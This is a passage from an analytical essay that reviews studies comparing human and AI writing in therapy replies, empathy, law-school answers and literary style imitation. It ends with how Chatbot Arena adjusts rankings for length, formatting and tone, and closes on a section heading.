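In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) gave their human writers much better conditions. They recruited 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with five to more than 20 years of experience. Nine had a background in couples therapy. The experts had a month to reply, at any length, to nine invented scenes from couples therapy, and they knew the researchers would compare their writing with ChatGPT's.

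The researchers also compared ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, with only the best therapist reply to each of the 18 scenes. They divided the therapists into two groups, which answered different halves of the scenes and voted on each other's replies. Each scene had six or seven replies to choose from.

The research team also helped ChatGPT by choosing its best reply from several and by writing a detailed prompt. The prompt told ChatGPT that it was competing against therapists and explained at length the "common factors" on which raters would judge it. These are qualities, such as empathy and cultural competence, that successful therapies of different schools are supposed to share. The therapists also knew about the common factors test, but the paper does not describe a comparable briefing for them.

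In March 2024, 830 adults in the United States read one reply to each scene, written by either the therapists or ChatGPT. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five statements, such as that it was caring and understanding or that a good therapist would say it. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 out of 35, and the therapists' averaged 26.12.

Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference and report an effect size of 1.63 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. The gap is 1.6 points in total, or about a third of a point per statement. An effect size of 1.63 would therefore require a standard deviation of only about one point on a scale that runs from 5 to 35. A later model in the paper has a standard deviation of about three points, which would make the effect about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rating of a ChatGPT reply would then be higher than one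 of a therapist's reply about 64% of the time, instead of the 88% implied by the published effect size.

So ChatGPT probably did beat a strong set of written replies, but by a modest margin.

### Guessing who wrote the reply

Participants also guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written each reply. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, so the blinding worked well on average.

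Accuracy varied widely between scenes. For one scene, 78% of readers correctly identified the therapist's reply, while for another, two-thirds thought ChatGPT had written the therapist's reply. About 400 readers judged each reply, so chance can't explain such lopsided guesses. Readers evidently shared an idea of what a chatbot sounds like, but it led them to the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

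Their ratings followed their guesses closely:

| Actual author | Readers who guessed ChatGPT | Readers who guessed a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25.50 | 29.97 |
| Therapist | 22.74 | 28.80 |

Replies scored 4.5 to 6.1 points higher among participants who guessed that a therapist wrote them (across a row). The actual author made a difference of only 1.2 to 2.8 points (down a column). Hatch and colleagues suggest that an underlying "technophobia" may be responsible. But participants rated each reply before guessing its author, so, as in the study by Garcia and colleagues, a low opinion of a reply may have led them to guess that an AI wrote it.

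### Longer and more positive

In the therapy study, ChatGPT's replies were 1.9 times as long as the therapists' and more positive in tone. They also contained more nouns and adjectives, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Hatch and colleagues think this may mean that ChatGPT did more to put the couple's problem in context. The extra nouns and adjectives could also be a sign of padding, and counting parts of speech can't distinguish the two.

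To test whether language explained ChatGPT's advantage, the researchers had software classify each reply, for instance as empathic or apathetic. ChatGPT led on empathy by 0.75 standard deviations before they adjusted for length and parts of speech and by 0.25 afterward, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The drop suggests that style may account for much of the lead in the software's scores, though the analysis used only 36 replies and made six adjustments. The researchers did not run the same test on people's ratings.

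*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), from the University of Cambridge, had thirty people score replies to nine situations, such as telling a patient about a serious illness or explaining that a laboratory had lost their samples. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, while health professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies usually scored higher.

The professionals were again a weak human baseline. They came from Prolific, their occupations ranged from doctor to veterinarian, and they spent 8 to 15 minutes on all nine replies, or less than two minutes each. The chatbots also benefited from some editing, since the researchers cut their general advice and kept the words they proposed saying to the patient.

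Neither study held answer length fixed. GPT-4 still seemed more empathetic than newspaper columnists when Howe and colleagues surveyed people using answers of equal length, so extra words are probably not the whole explanation. But columnists aren't therapists, and none of these studies of emotional support included a comparable test.

### One reply, read by a stranger

Hatch and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sample scene in which one partner has been feeling very low and objects to being told to "snap out of it". A good written reply would acknowledge the hurt without blaming the other partner. In a real session, a therapist might say almost nothing at first, or might ask how long this has been going on and whether the person has thought about suicide. The therapist might also ask the other partner what they were afraid of when they said that. Any of these responses could be better therapy than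 a thoughtful paragraph but might score worse with an outside rater who reads one message and never sees the couple's reply.

The same problem affected the Reddit study, where some of the physicians' replies only asked for more information. It is more serious in therapy, where questions are much of the treatment. A therapist also has to risk displeasing the client. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the Association for Psychological Science's article *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that human connection requires "exposure to real-world disagreement and feedback". A challenge that would help in the sixth session, once the client trusts the therapist, may seem harsh to a third-party rater who has read only four sentences about the client.

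These tests rate answers, so they can't measure the value of silence. Jeremy Howick, who directs a center for empathic health care at the University of Leicester, argues in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that no chatbot can sit quietly with a dying patient when words fail. He adds that none of the 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues measured harm, such as missed warning signs.

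Ratings of understanding call for particular caution. ELIZA, the program in the therapy study's title, used simple rules to imitate a therapist in the 1960s. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that it showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". GPT-4 does far more than ELIZA did, but a reader's impression that a message shows understanding is still weak evidence that the model understands the person. It is also no evidence that the person will feel better next month, which researchers can learn only from trials of therapy chatbots.

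### When the rater is the person who needed support

Recipients can judge whether a reply fits their own situation, which strangers can't. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were facing, and sent each of them a reply from an AI or another person. The researchers varied the stated author separately from the actual one. AI replies made recipients feel more heard and identified their emotions more accurately, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note in their summary of the study that recipients felt equally heard by either source when both kinds of reply were correctly labeled.

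The human writers in that study were laypeople, so a tie is not a strong result for the AI. Yin and colleagues also had third-party raters examine the replies, and found that the AI concentrated on emotional support while people offered more practical suggestions. This helps explain the AI's advantage on a scale about feeling heard. The suggestions might have been more useful to someone with an eviction notice, but they would not have counted toward the score.

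The most useful recent study on this question is Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). The researchers let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply before reading either, and labeled every reply truthfully. In the first three experiments, participants imagined themselves in an invented situation. In the fourth, 148 people each described six experiences of their own for which they wanted empathy and chose a source for each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of each person's experiences, from GPT-4o or a Prolific user, and 140 participants came back to rate them.

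| Experiment | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead on feeling heard (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined quality score) |
| 2 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Prolific users, replying to real experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People chose the human more often in every experiment but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they read. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

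Comparing the second and third experiments in the table gives about as direct a sign as these studies offer that a large AI lead can reflect mediocre human writing. Both experiments used students from a large US university, but the third replaced the research assistants' replies with the better human ones that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, and the AI's lead fell by three-quarters. The drop may also have other causes, because the situations and the AI replies changed too, and the new set included happy events, where AI has less of an advantage.

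The AI lead also seems smaller among the students who imagined being the recipient than among the original third-party raters. The students reported a gap of about 0.2 on a seven-point scale, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues, using the same pool of replies, found gaps of 0.27 to 0.50 on a five-point scale when the replies were labeled. One reason may be that the original raters saw the two replies side by side, which makes any difference more obvious, while people who need comfort normally see only one.

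The fourth experiment comes closest to real support. Participants rated an AI reply to one experience, for which they had chosen AI, and a human reply to another, for which they had chosen a human. If they saved the more painful or complicated experiences for a person, the human writers had the harder task. People who always chose the same source could not contribute to the comparison. The AI's lead of 0.26 points therefore reflects how these people felt about the replies they had asked for, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o would have done better on the same experience.

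### Talking back and forth

Receiving a single reply is different from having a conversation. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied support after small unpleasant events, such as a rude remark. They ran six experiments with 3,341 employed US adults. In four of the experiments, participants talked with an AI or a human helper about actual experiences.

Participants who received support from an AI were less afraid that the helper would judge them, which improved their well-being. They also felt that the AI exceeded their expectations of its empathy by more than human helpers did, which made its support seem more effective. The second finding partly reflects how little empathy they expected from an AI, and exceeding low expectations doesn't necessarily make it a better helper.

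Raveendhran and Foulk measured all of this immediately after the conversation, and participants discussed only minor troubles with a helper they didn't know well. Fear of judgment may matter less with an old friend, or with a therapist who already knows about the person's worst problems.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German university students exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner they believed to be live. The partner's answers were actually prewritten, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google model accessed in February 2024. When the researchers presented every partner as human, participants felt closer to the AI than to the real students after the personal questions. Labeling the partner as AI reduced closeness and removed this advantage, though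 participants still came to feel somewhat close to it.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, because its answers contained more about the self, emotions and relationships. But PaLM 2 was playing fictional students, so what it disclosed was invented. Participants had responded to a sign of trust that would normally involve some risk for the other person. All the blinded comparisons of emotional support have a milder form of this problem. A person and an AI can write "I'm so sorry, that sounds terrible" equally well, but raters who don't know the source can't tell whether anyone is sorry.

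### Why the label matters

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured the AI label effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described their own emotional situations. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than participants who were told it came from an AI, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held for short and long replies, with and without delays, and for different language models.

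Some participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human author had help from an AI, and they rated the reply lower than other participants did. If that suspicion becomes common as more people use AI to write personal messages, written sympathy from humans may lose some of its value too.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that an AI label also lowers empathy ratings for medical advice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the label lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People may be reacting to sincerity, since an AI can accurately describe why a situation is painful, but its claim to share the pain is hard to believe.

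Another explanation is that empathy is valuable because it takes the giver's time and attention. The evidence for this is mixed. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and that this link was generally stronger for human writers. But participants also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones, even though they knew an AI had written them. They may have been judging effort by how detailed the replies were, or answering as if the AI were a person.

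*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate the same language as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. Paradoxically, people still tend to prefer human empathy when they have a choice. According to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, the review covers 23 studies, which most commonly have independent raters score replies to short descriptions of a problem. Many of the studies are short-term.

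But believing that a helper is an AI does not always make support worse. In Raveendhran and Foulk's first two experiments, which simulated the support, people reported better well-being when they thought it came from an AI, because they felt less exposed to judgment. So people can find it easier to confide in a chatbot even if its sympathy means less to them.

Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting an immediate one from a chatbot. Whether this preference for human empathy is a mistake depends partly on whether it matters that somebody is listening, or only that the person feels heard.

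In the study by Wenger and colleagues, about 48% of people seeking empathy for their own experiences chose a human most of the time, 26% chose AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly. If people who already confide in chatbots resemble those who mostly chose AI, the average label effect may overstate how much knowing a response came from AI bothers them.

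## Law professors and trained fiction writers as judges

Members of the public did most of the judging of advice and sympathy in the studies above. Specialists should be harder to impress, because a contracts professor can tell when a fluent paragraph misstates a rule, and a trained novelist can recognize a bad metaphor. If AI wins on polish alone, its lead should shrink or disappear when experts are the judges.

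Earlier studies with expert raters had mixed results. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answers to those on Reddit but rejected chatbot answers in the Hannover study, and the panel of ethics experts who compared GPT-4 with Appiah was too small to support firm conclusions. Two newer studies, one of law and one of fiction, collected far more expert judgments. The law professors preferred AI answers by about three to one, while the fiction writers rejected ordinary AI prose by nearly the same margin.

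### Sixteen contracts professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught first-year contract law from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools took part. Fifteen had tenure, and six taught at schools ranked in the top 14 nationally.

Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten were about a legal doctrine, ten were about the policy behind a rule, and ten were hypotheticals, which required applying the law to invented facts. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there, and the question is whether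 the winner can still claim the prize.

Each professor then answered about ten questions, none of them their own. Two Google systems answered all 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model that Google partly tuned for education, and NotebookLM answers from documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook.

In August 2025, the professors judged the answers. They saw two unsigned answers at a time, never including their own, and picked the one they would rather give to a student. They had to choose even if the answers seemed equally good. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. They preferred Gemini's answers to other professors' answers 75.9% of the time, and NotebookLM's 74.7% of the time.

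Judges could also flag any answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors'. Rates for individual professors ran from 1% to almost 40%, so some did better than the AI and others did much worse. The flags are the judges' opinions, and nobody later checked the flagged or unflagged answers against the law.

The judges were probably coauthors of the paper. It has 16 authors from outside Stanford, at 14 law schools, which matches the panel exactly, although the paper does not state that they are the same people. Three of these authors, Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone, wrote the casebook. Coauthors may want a striking result, but these judges were also comparing their own profession with a machine, so it is hard to guess which side their interests would have led them to favor.

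The judges knew that the study was about AI. The instructions warned them not to treat encouraging phrases such as "This is a great question!" as a sign of AI, because many of the professors had written such phrases too. Salinas and colleagues report no test of whether the judges could guess the source anyway. Earlier work suggests that guessing correctly would have lowered the AI's ratings. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated legal documents as more correct when the label named a human author, even though correctness should be the quality least influenced by a label.

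### Ninety words in three minutes

Salinas and colleagues controlled answer length more carefully than the Reddit study did. The sample answers that the professors submitted with their questions averaged about 90 words. The researchers told both AI systems to aim for 90 words, stay between 50 and 108, and go up to 155 only if the question needed it. They also told the systems to avoid bullet points and to answer as a law professor would in office hours.

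The match was still imperfect. The range of 50 to 108 words covers the middle half of the sample answers, so a quarter of those answers had fewer than 50 words, while the AI was instructed not to write so little. The professors wrote their answers for the actual comparison later and did not have to stay within that range.

Length mattered to the judges even within these narrow limits. Of the seven features the researchers tested, it was the strongest predictor of a win by a clear margin. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would win about 65% of the time. Answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices, such as questions to the student, tended to win less often. The law professors seem to have favored longer, denser answers, which is a little surprising for answers meant to help a confused first-year student. In *It Cannot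 Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, lawyers and law students likewise preferred the wordier document.

These seven features did not fully account for the AI's lead. When Salinas and colleagues predicted each vote from the features alone, the AI won more often than predicted. They take this as evidence that content explains part of the lead, and it probably does. But the features are crude measures, such as question marks, sentence lengths and legal references, and they miss some of what makes a paragraph well written. The unexplained part of the lead could therefore come from better legal content or better prose.

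The human baseline is a bigger worry. The professors were accomplished teachers, but the researchers told them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research or long thought. For the earlier sample answers, the researchers had suggested imagining a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. Salinas and colleagues do not report how long the professors took. Typing 90 words at 40 words a minute takes more than two minutes, which would leave about 45 seconds for thinking and revising.

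The researchers wanted to reproduce office hours, where professors answer off the cuff, but those answers are spoken, and people don't expect speech to read like an edited paragraph. Gemini can produce an edited paragraph in seconds. The result is good evidence that a student who wants a quick written answer will get a better one from Gemini than from a busy professor, at least in the opinion of other professors. It is much weaker evidence about what the same professors could write in half an hour, the minimum the drug information service in Hannover usually spent on an answer.

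The professors marked 14 of their 153 answers as being on topics they did not teach or had needed to look up. Leaving those answers out barely changed the results, so unfamiliar questions do not explain why the professors did poorly.

### Which questions, and which professors

Gemini did only slightly better at recalling cases than at applying the law to new facts. It won 77% of the comparisons on cases and statutes and 74% on hypotheticals, with doctrine and policy in between. NotebookLM showed the same pattern. Having the casebook gave it no advantage over Gemini, which evidently knew first-year contract law well enough already. Even on questions that the casebook answers, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini.

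Salinas and colleagues present law as a field of judgment, where two opposing answers can both be good. Sarath Sanga, a Yale law professor and coauthor, told Stanford University (2026) that most fields where AI gets tested have a right answer, but "in law, there often isn't". But the professors who submitted the study's questions labeled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. One of those eight asks how much money a car dealer can recover from a customer who backed out of a purchase.

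So the study could have measured accuracy on more than half of its questions and checked whether the answers the judges preferred were also correct. The researchers' framing fits the policy questions better, since only one of the ten had a clear answer. AI led on the policy questions too.

Results varied far more between professors than between types of question. The best of the 16 professors tied with the AI, winning 51% of comparisons, while the worst won 3%. The AI therefore beat the average professor but not the best one. The 51% slightly overstates the best professor's ability, because that professor was picked out after the fact and some of the lead over colleagues will be luck.

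As judges, the professors were much more alike. All 16 preferred the AI overall, so the result did not depend on a few AI enthusiasts. The typical professor chose the AI in 76% of comparisons, and the least enthusiastic chose it in 56%. Professors whose own answers did best were about as willing as the others to choose the AI, which counts against the idea that a really good lawyer would find its answers less convincing.

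### How often the judges agreed

Salinas and colleagues also wanted to show that the professors shared a professional standard and not just a liking for AI answers. They looked at pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two judges had seen. Two judges made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. The researchers compared these figures with the minimum agreement their formula gave for the AI's share of the votes. Agreement was higher than this minimum, so they concluded that the judges had a common standard.

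That conclusion does not follow from the comparison. Suppose that K judges see a pair and c of them choose the AI. The paper's formulas are:

agreement = 1 − 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

minimum = |1 − 2c/K|

Both depend only on the vote count, so the gap between them can be worked out in advance. With four judges it looks like this:

| Votes (AI to professor) | Agreement | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
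| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The gap appears only when each side has at least two judges, and it is largest when the judges are evenly split, so an evenly split panel would score best on this test of agreement.

A more useful benchmark is how often two judges would agree if each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time, regardless of the answers' content. They would both pick Gemini in 0.76² of cases and both pick the professor in 0.24², so they would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement on policy questions was well above that. On the other three types it was only 2 to 5 points higher, so the judges shared little there beyond a general preference for Gemini.

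The judges did share some idea of a good answer. Otherwise, the professors' success rates against the AI could hardly have ranged from 3 to 51%. Judges were also more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's when their colleagues had rated that professor's answers highly. This is better evidence of a common standard than the agreement test, although it doesn't show how much the standard depends on legal accuracy and how much on good writing.

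### What a short answer leaves out

Wally Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, called the result "genuinely provocative" but cautioned that it does not prove that AI "understands law". Salinas and colleagues call their study an encouraging first indication about short answers, not proof that students would learn more, and they propose randomized trials in actual courses.

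Salinas and colleagues also respond to earlier evaluations, such as *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* by Ouellette and colleagues, many of which concluded that leading models were not yet good enough for legal analysis or for advising students. They give three reasons for the disagreement. They compared AI with actual professors instead of an ideal answer, tested newer models that reason at length before answering, and measured preference where others had measured accuracy. The first two are improvements, but the third is a weakness, because after a quick reading a judge may prefer an answer that would fail an accuracy check. In the researchers' trial runs, judges spent about 45 seconds on each pair.

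A 90-word answer leaves out much of what teachers do. For example, a professor who hears a muddled question can ask what the student thinks the rule is and trace the confusion to earlier material. Only two of the 40 questions had a false premise, so the study barely tested whether the AI would correct a student who had misunderstood something basic. It did not test follow-up questions, feedback on a student's own argument, or research into an unsettled point of law. First-year contracts is also among the best documented subjects in legal education, and a model may be less reliable on an obscure local regulation.

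In mathematics, by contrast, one study found a preference for human answers to students' questions. *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) took 16 questions that students had asked its authors over the years and compared the authors' answers with an AI's, without naming the source. The human answer was the favorite on 12 questions and the AI's on one. These teachers had met the confused students in person, so they may have understood better than an AI what the students were asking. The AI answers date from July 2025 at the latest, so a current model might do better.

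The law results are also more than a year old. To update them, Salinas and colleagues had another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge 42,652 further pairs. This model had agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and ChatGPT 5.4 second. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, no person judged these answers, and an AI that has learned to vote like the professors will probably share their bias toward longer answers.

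### Imitating fifty authors

Trained fiction writers were much less impressed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. The researchers were interested in copyright and in whether AI prose could compete in the market with the work of authors whose books the AI was trained on.

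The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. They earned $75 per passage and could take as long as they liked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions.

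The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on books by 30 living authors. They bought the books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They left the passage that the writers were imitating out of the training data, and checked that the models' output did not copy sentences from the books.

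The 28 MFA writers and 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific judged the passages blind. The MFA writers never judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written passage of each pair. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the study directly tests whether expertise matters. The law study could not test this because no students took part.

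Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. When readers must pick one of the two, the second figure is simply the first turned upside down. If p is the AI's preference rate, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

So an odds ratio of 0.13 does not mean that readers chose the human passage eight times as often. It means that they chose the AI about 27% of the time, or a little less than three wins for the human to each win for the AI. The probabilities that the researchers publish for the fine-tuned models agree with this conversion, which gives the following preference rates:

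| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General | Closer in style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

General readers mildly preferred the prompted AI's writing, while trained readers clearly preferred the human writing. A study with only general readers would have concluded that ordinary chatbots already wrote at least as well as graduates of elite writing programs. In their 2026 revision, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, close to the 57% among general readers in this study.

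The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, agreement beyond chance was 0.41 out of 1 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers, which means two general readers judging the same pair agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The general readers' 57% preference was real, since it held up over thousands of votes, but it was slight, and their tastes varied widely.

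Fine-tuning led both groups to prefer the AI. The trained readers' preference on quality was the weakest of the four, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63%, and it rests on only 30 AI passages, one for each author. But when the researchers combined both groups of readers, the AI was ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

The contest between the fine-tuned AI and the writers was not quite even. The models had trained on nearly everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. GPT-4o also edited the models' passages, with instructions to fix grammar, awkward phrasing and lapses of logic. The paper describes no such editing of the writers' passages, though it might have won them a few more votes.

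### The sound of AI

The trained readers may have changed their minds because the fine-tuned passages read less like AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. It identified 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained readers tended to like a passage less the more AI-like Pangram rated it. This relationship was much weaker for general readers.

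The researchers had Claude list the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers checked the list by hand. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's AI score and the trained readers' dislike of it. The three style features the researchers measured accounted for about 25% together, so most of what put the trained readers off went unmeasured. Readers sometimes objected to the same phrase, such as a strained metaphor involving uncooked spaghetti. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was close to zero.

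As in Hannover, the raters may have marked the AI down because they recognized it. The study can't rule this out, because nobody asked the MFA readers to guess the source. But recognition would need a large effect to explain a 27% preference rate for the AI, which is about 1.0 below a tie on the log-odds scale. Naming the source of ethical advice in the Wharton experiment moved preferences by only 0.32 on that scale. Writers may resent AI more than most people do, given how many authors are suing the companies that make it. Still, it seems more likely that they mainly disliked the prose, especially since they had to justify each choice with evidence from the text.

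A cliché in a novel is a fault in the work itself, so style is not a confound in fiction as it is in medicine, where a doctor's advice can be sound but badly phrased. The human and the AI had the same summary of events, so nearly everything the readers judged was style in some sense.

### Why the two panels disagreed

The law professors chose prompted AI about 75% of the time and the fiction writers about 27%. Part of the reason may be that the two groups wanted different kinds of writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Those qualities are serious defects in a short story, but they are close to what a worried student needs from an explanation of promissory estoppel. RLHF rewards broad appeal, which suits an explanation far better than it suits literature.

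The human baselines differed just as much. The professors had three minutes and were told not to think for long, while the fiction writers had unlimited time, were paid for each passage and were encouraged to produce their best work. If the fiction writers had been as rushed, they might have lost too. The AI systems also differed, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than any model in the fiction study and could reason before it answered. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the subject.

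Experts' approval is still better evidence of quality than the public's. The MFA readers saw faults that the general readers missed, and they largely agreed on where the faults were. Law professors who prefer an AI's answer have at least had the chance to notice any legal errors in it.

But the fiction study also shows how much a change of style can affect experts' judgments. Trained readers preferred the AI passages on quality 27% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, although the models worked from the same kind of plot summary in both cases. That is a shift of about 1.3 on the log-odds scale, compared with roughly 0.5 among general readers. The comparison is rough, because the fine-tuned passages covered fewer authors and came only from GPT-4o. Even so, the experts appear to have been more sensitive to style than general readers. This sensitivity is desirable in a judge of fiction,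 but it could be a weakness in a judge of legal answers if professors rely partly on how well an answer is written when they should be checking the law.

Salinas and colleagues could test this fairly easily by having an editor rewrite the professors' 153 answers in Gemini's style and asking the same judges to vote again.

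## Whether raters reward length, formatting and flattery

A physician's answer and ChatGPT's differ in length, layout, warmth and medical knowledge, and a study with a few hundred answers can do little to separate their effects on raters. Votes between chatbots make these effects easier to separate, because there are far more votes and the models combine style and ability in many different ways. By April 2025, the ranking site Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, had collected more than three million votes on over 400 models. Researchers have also run experiments that change one feature of a reply, such as whether it takes the user's side.

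### Taking length out of a ranking

In mid-2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. In August, Li and colleagues tested whether style was responsible, using their adjustment for length and layout. Written out in full, it is:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

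Here β is the strength of each model, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. Ranking the models by β alone predicts how they would do if their answers always had the same length and layout.

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts. Length had the largest effect, much larger than layout's.

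Style did not fully explain raters' preferences. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which is based on a reading of individual contests, describes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks but also criticizes Claude for refusing too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so adjusting for length may remove some of the penalty for refusing, as if it were a matter of style.

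Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes people cast during ordinary chatbot conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the other 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the decided votes. Nearly 89% of the users had a college degree, so the preference for long answers is not limited to less educated readers.

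Those percentages do not show how much length itself helped, because a model that writes more may also be a better model. Scale AI therefore recalculated its ranking with an adjustment for each feature. These are some of the resulting positions, including ties:

| Model | No adjustment | Length | Layout | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
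| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models, which wrote long answers, dropped in the ranking when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose four places when the adjustment covered formatting.

Tone affects votes too. In April 2025, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

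The site is now called Arena, and it still extends the Bradley–Terry model to control for style, according to Arena's *FAQ*. But in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it went back to ranking search tools without style control by default, because style affected votes differently there and the team wanted to study how.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison. Voters in those chats favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to adjust for each bias. A ranking of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, launched in June 2026 and also uses people's behavior, such as whether they download the finished files or ask for another attempt.

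### When style is part of the help

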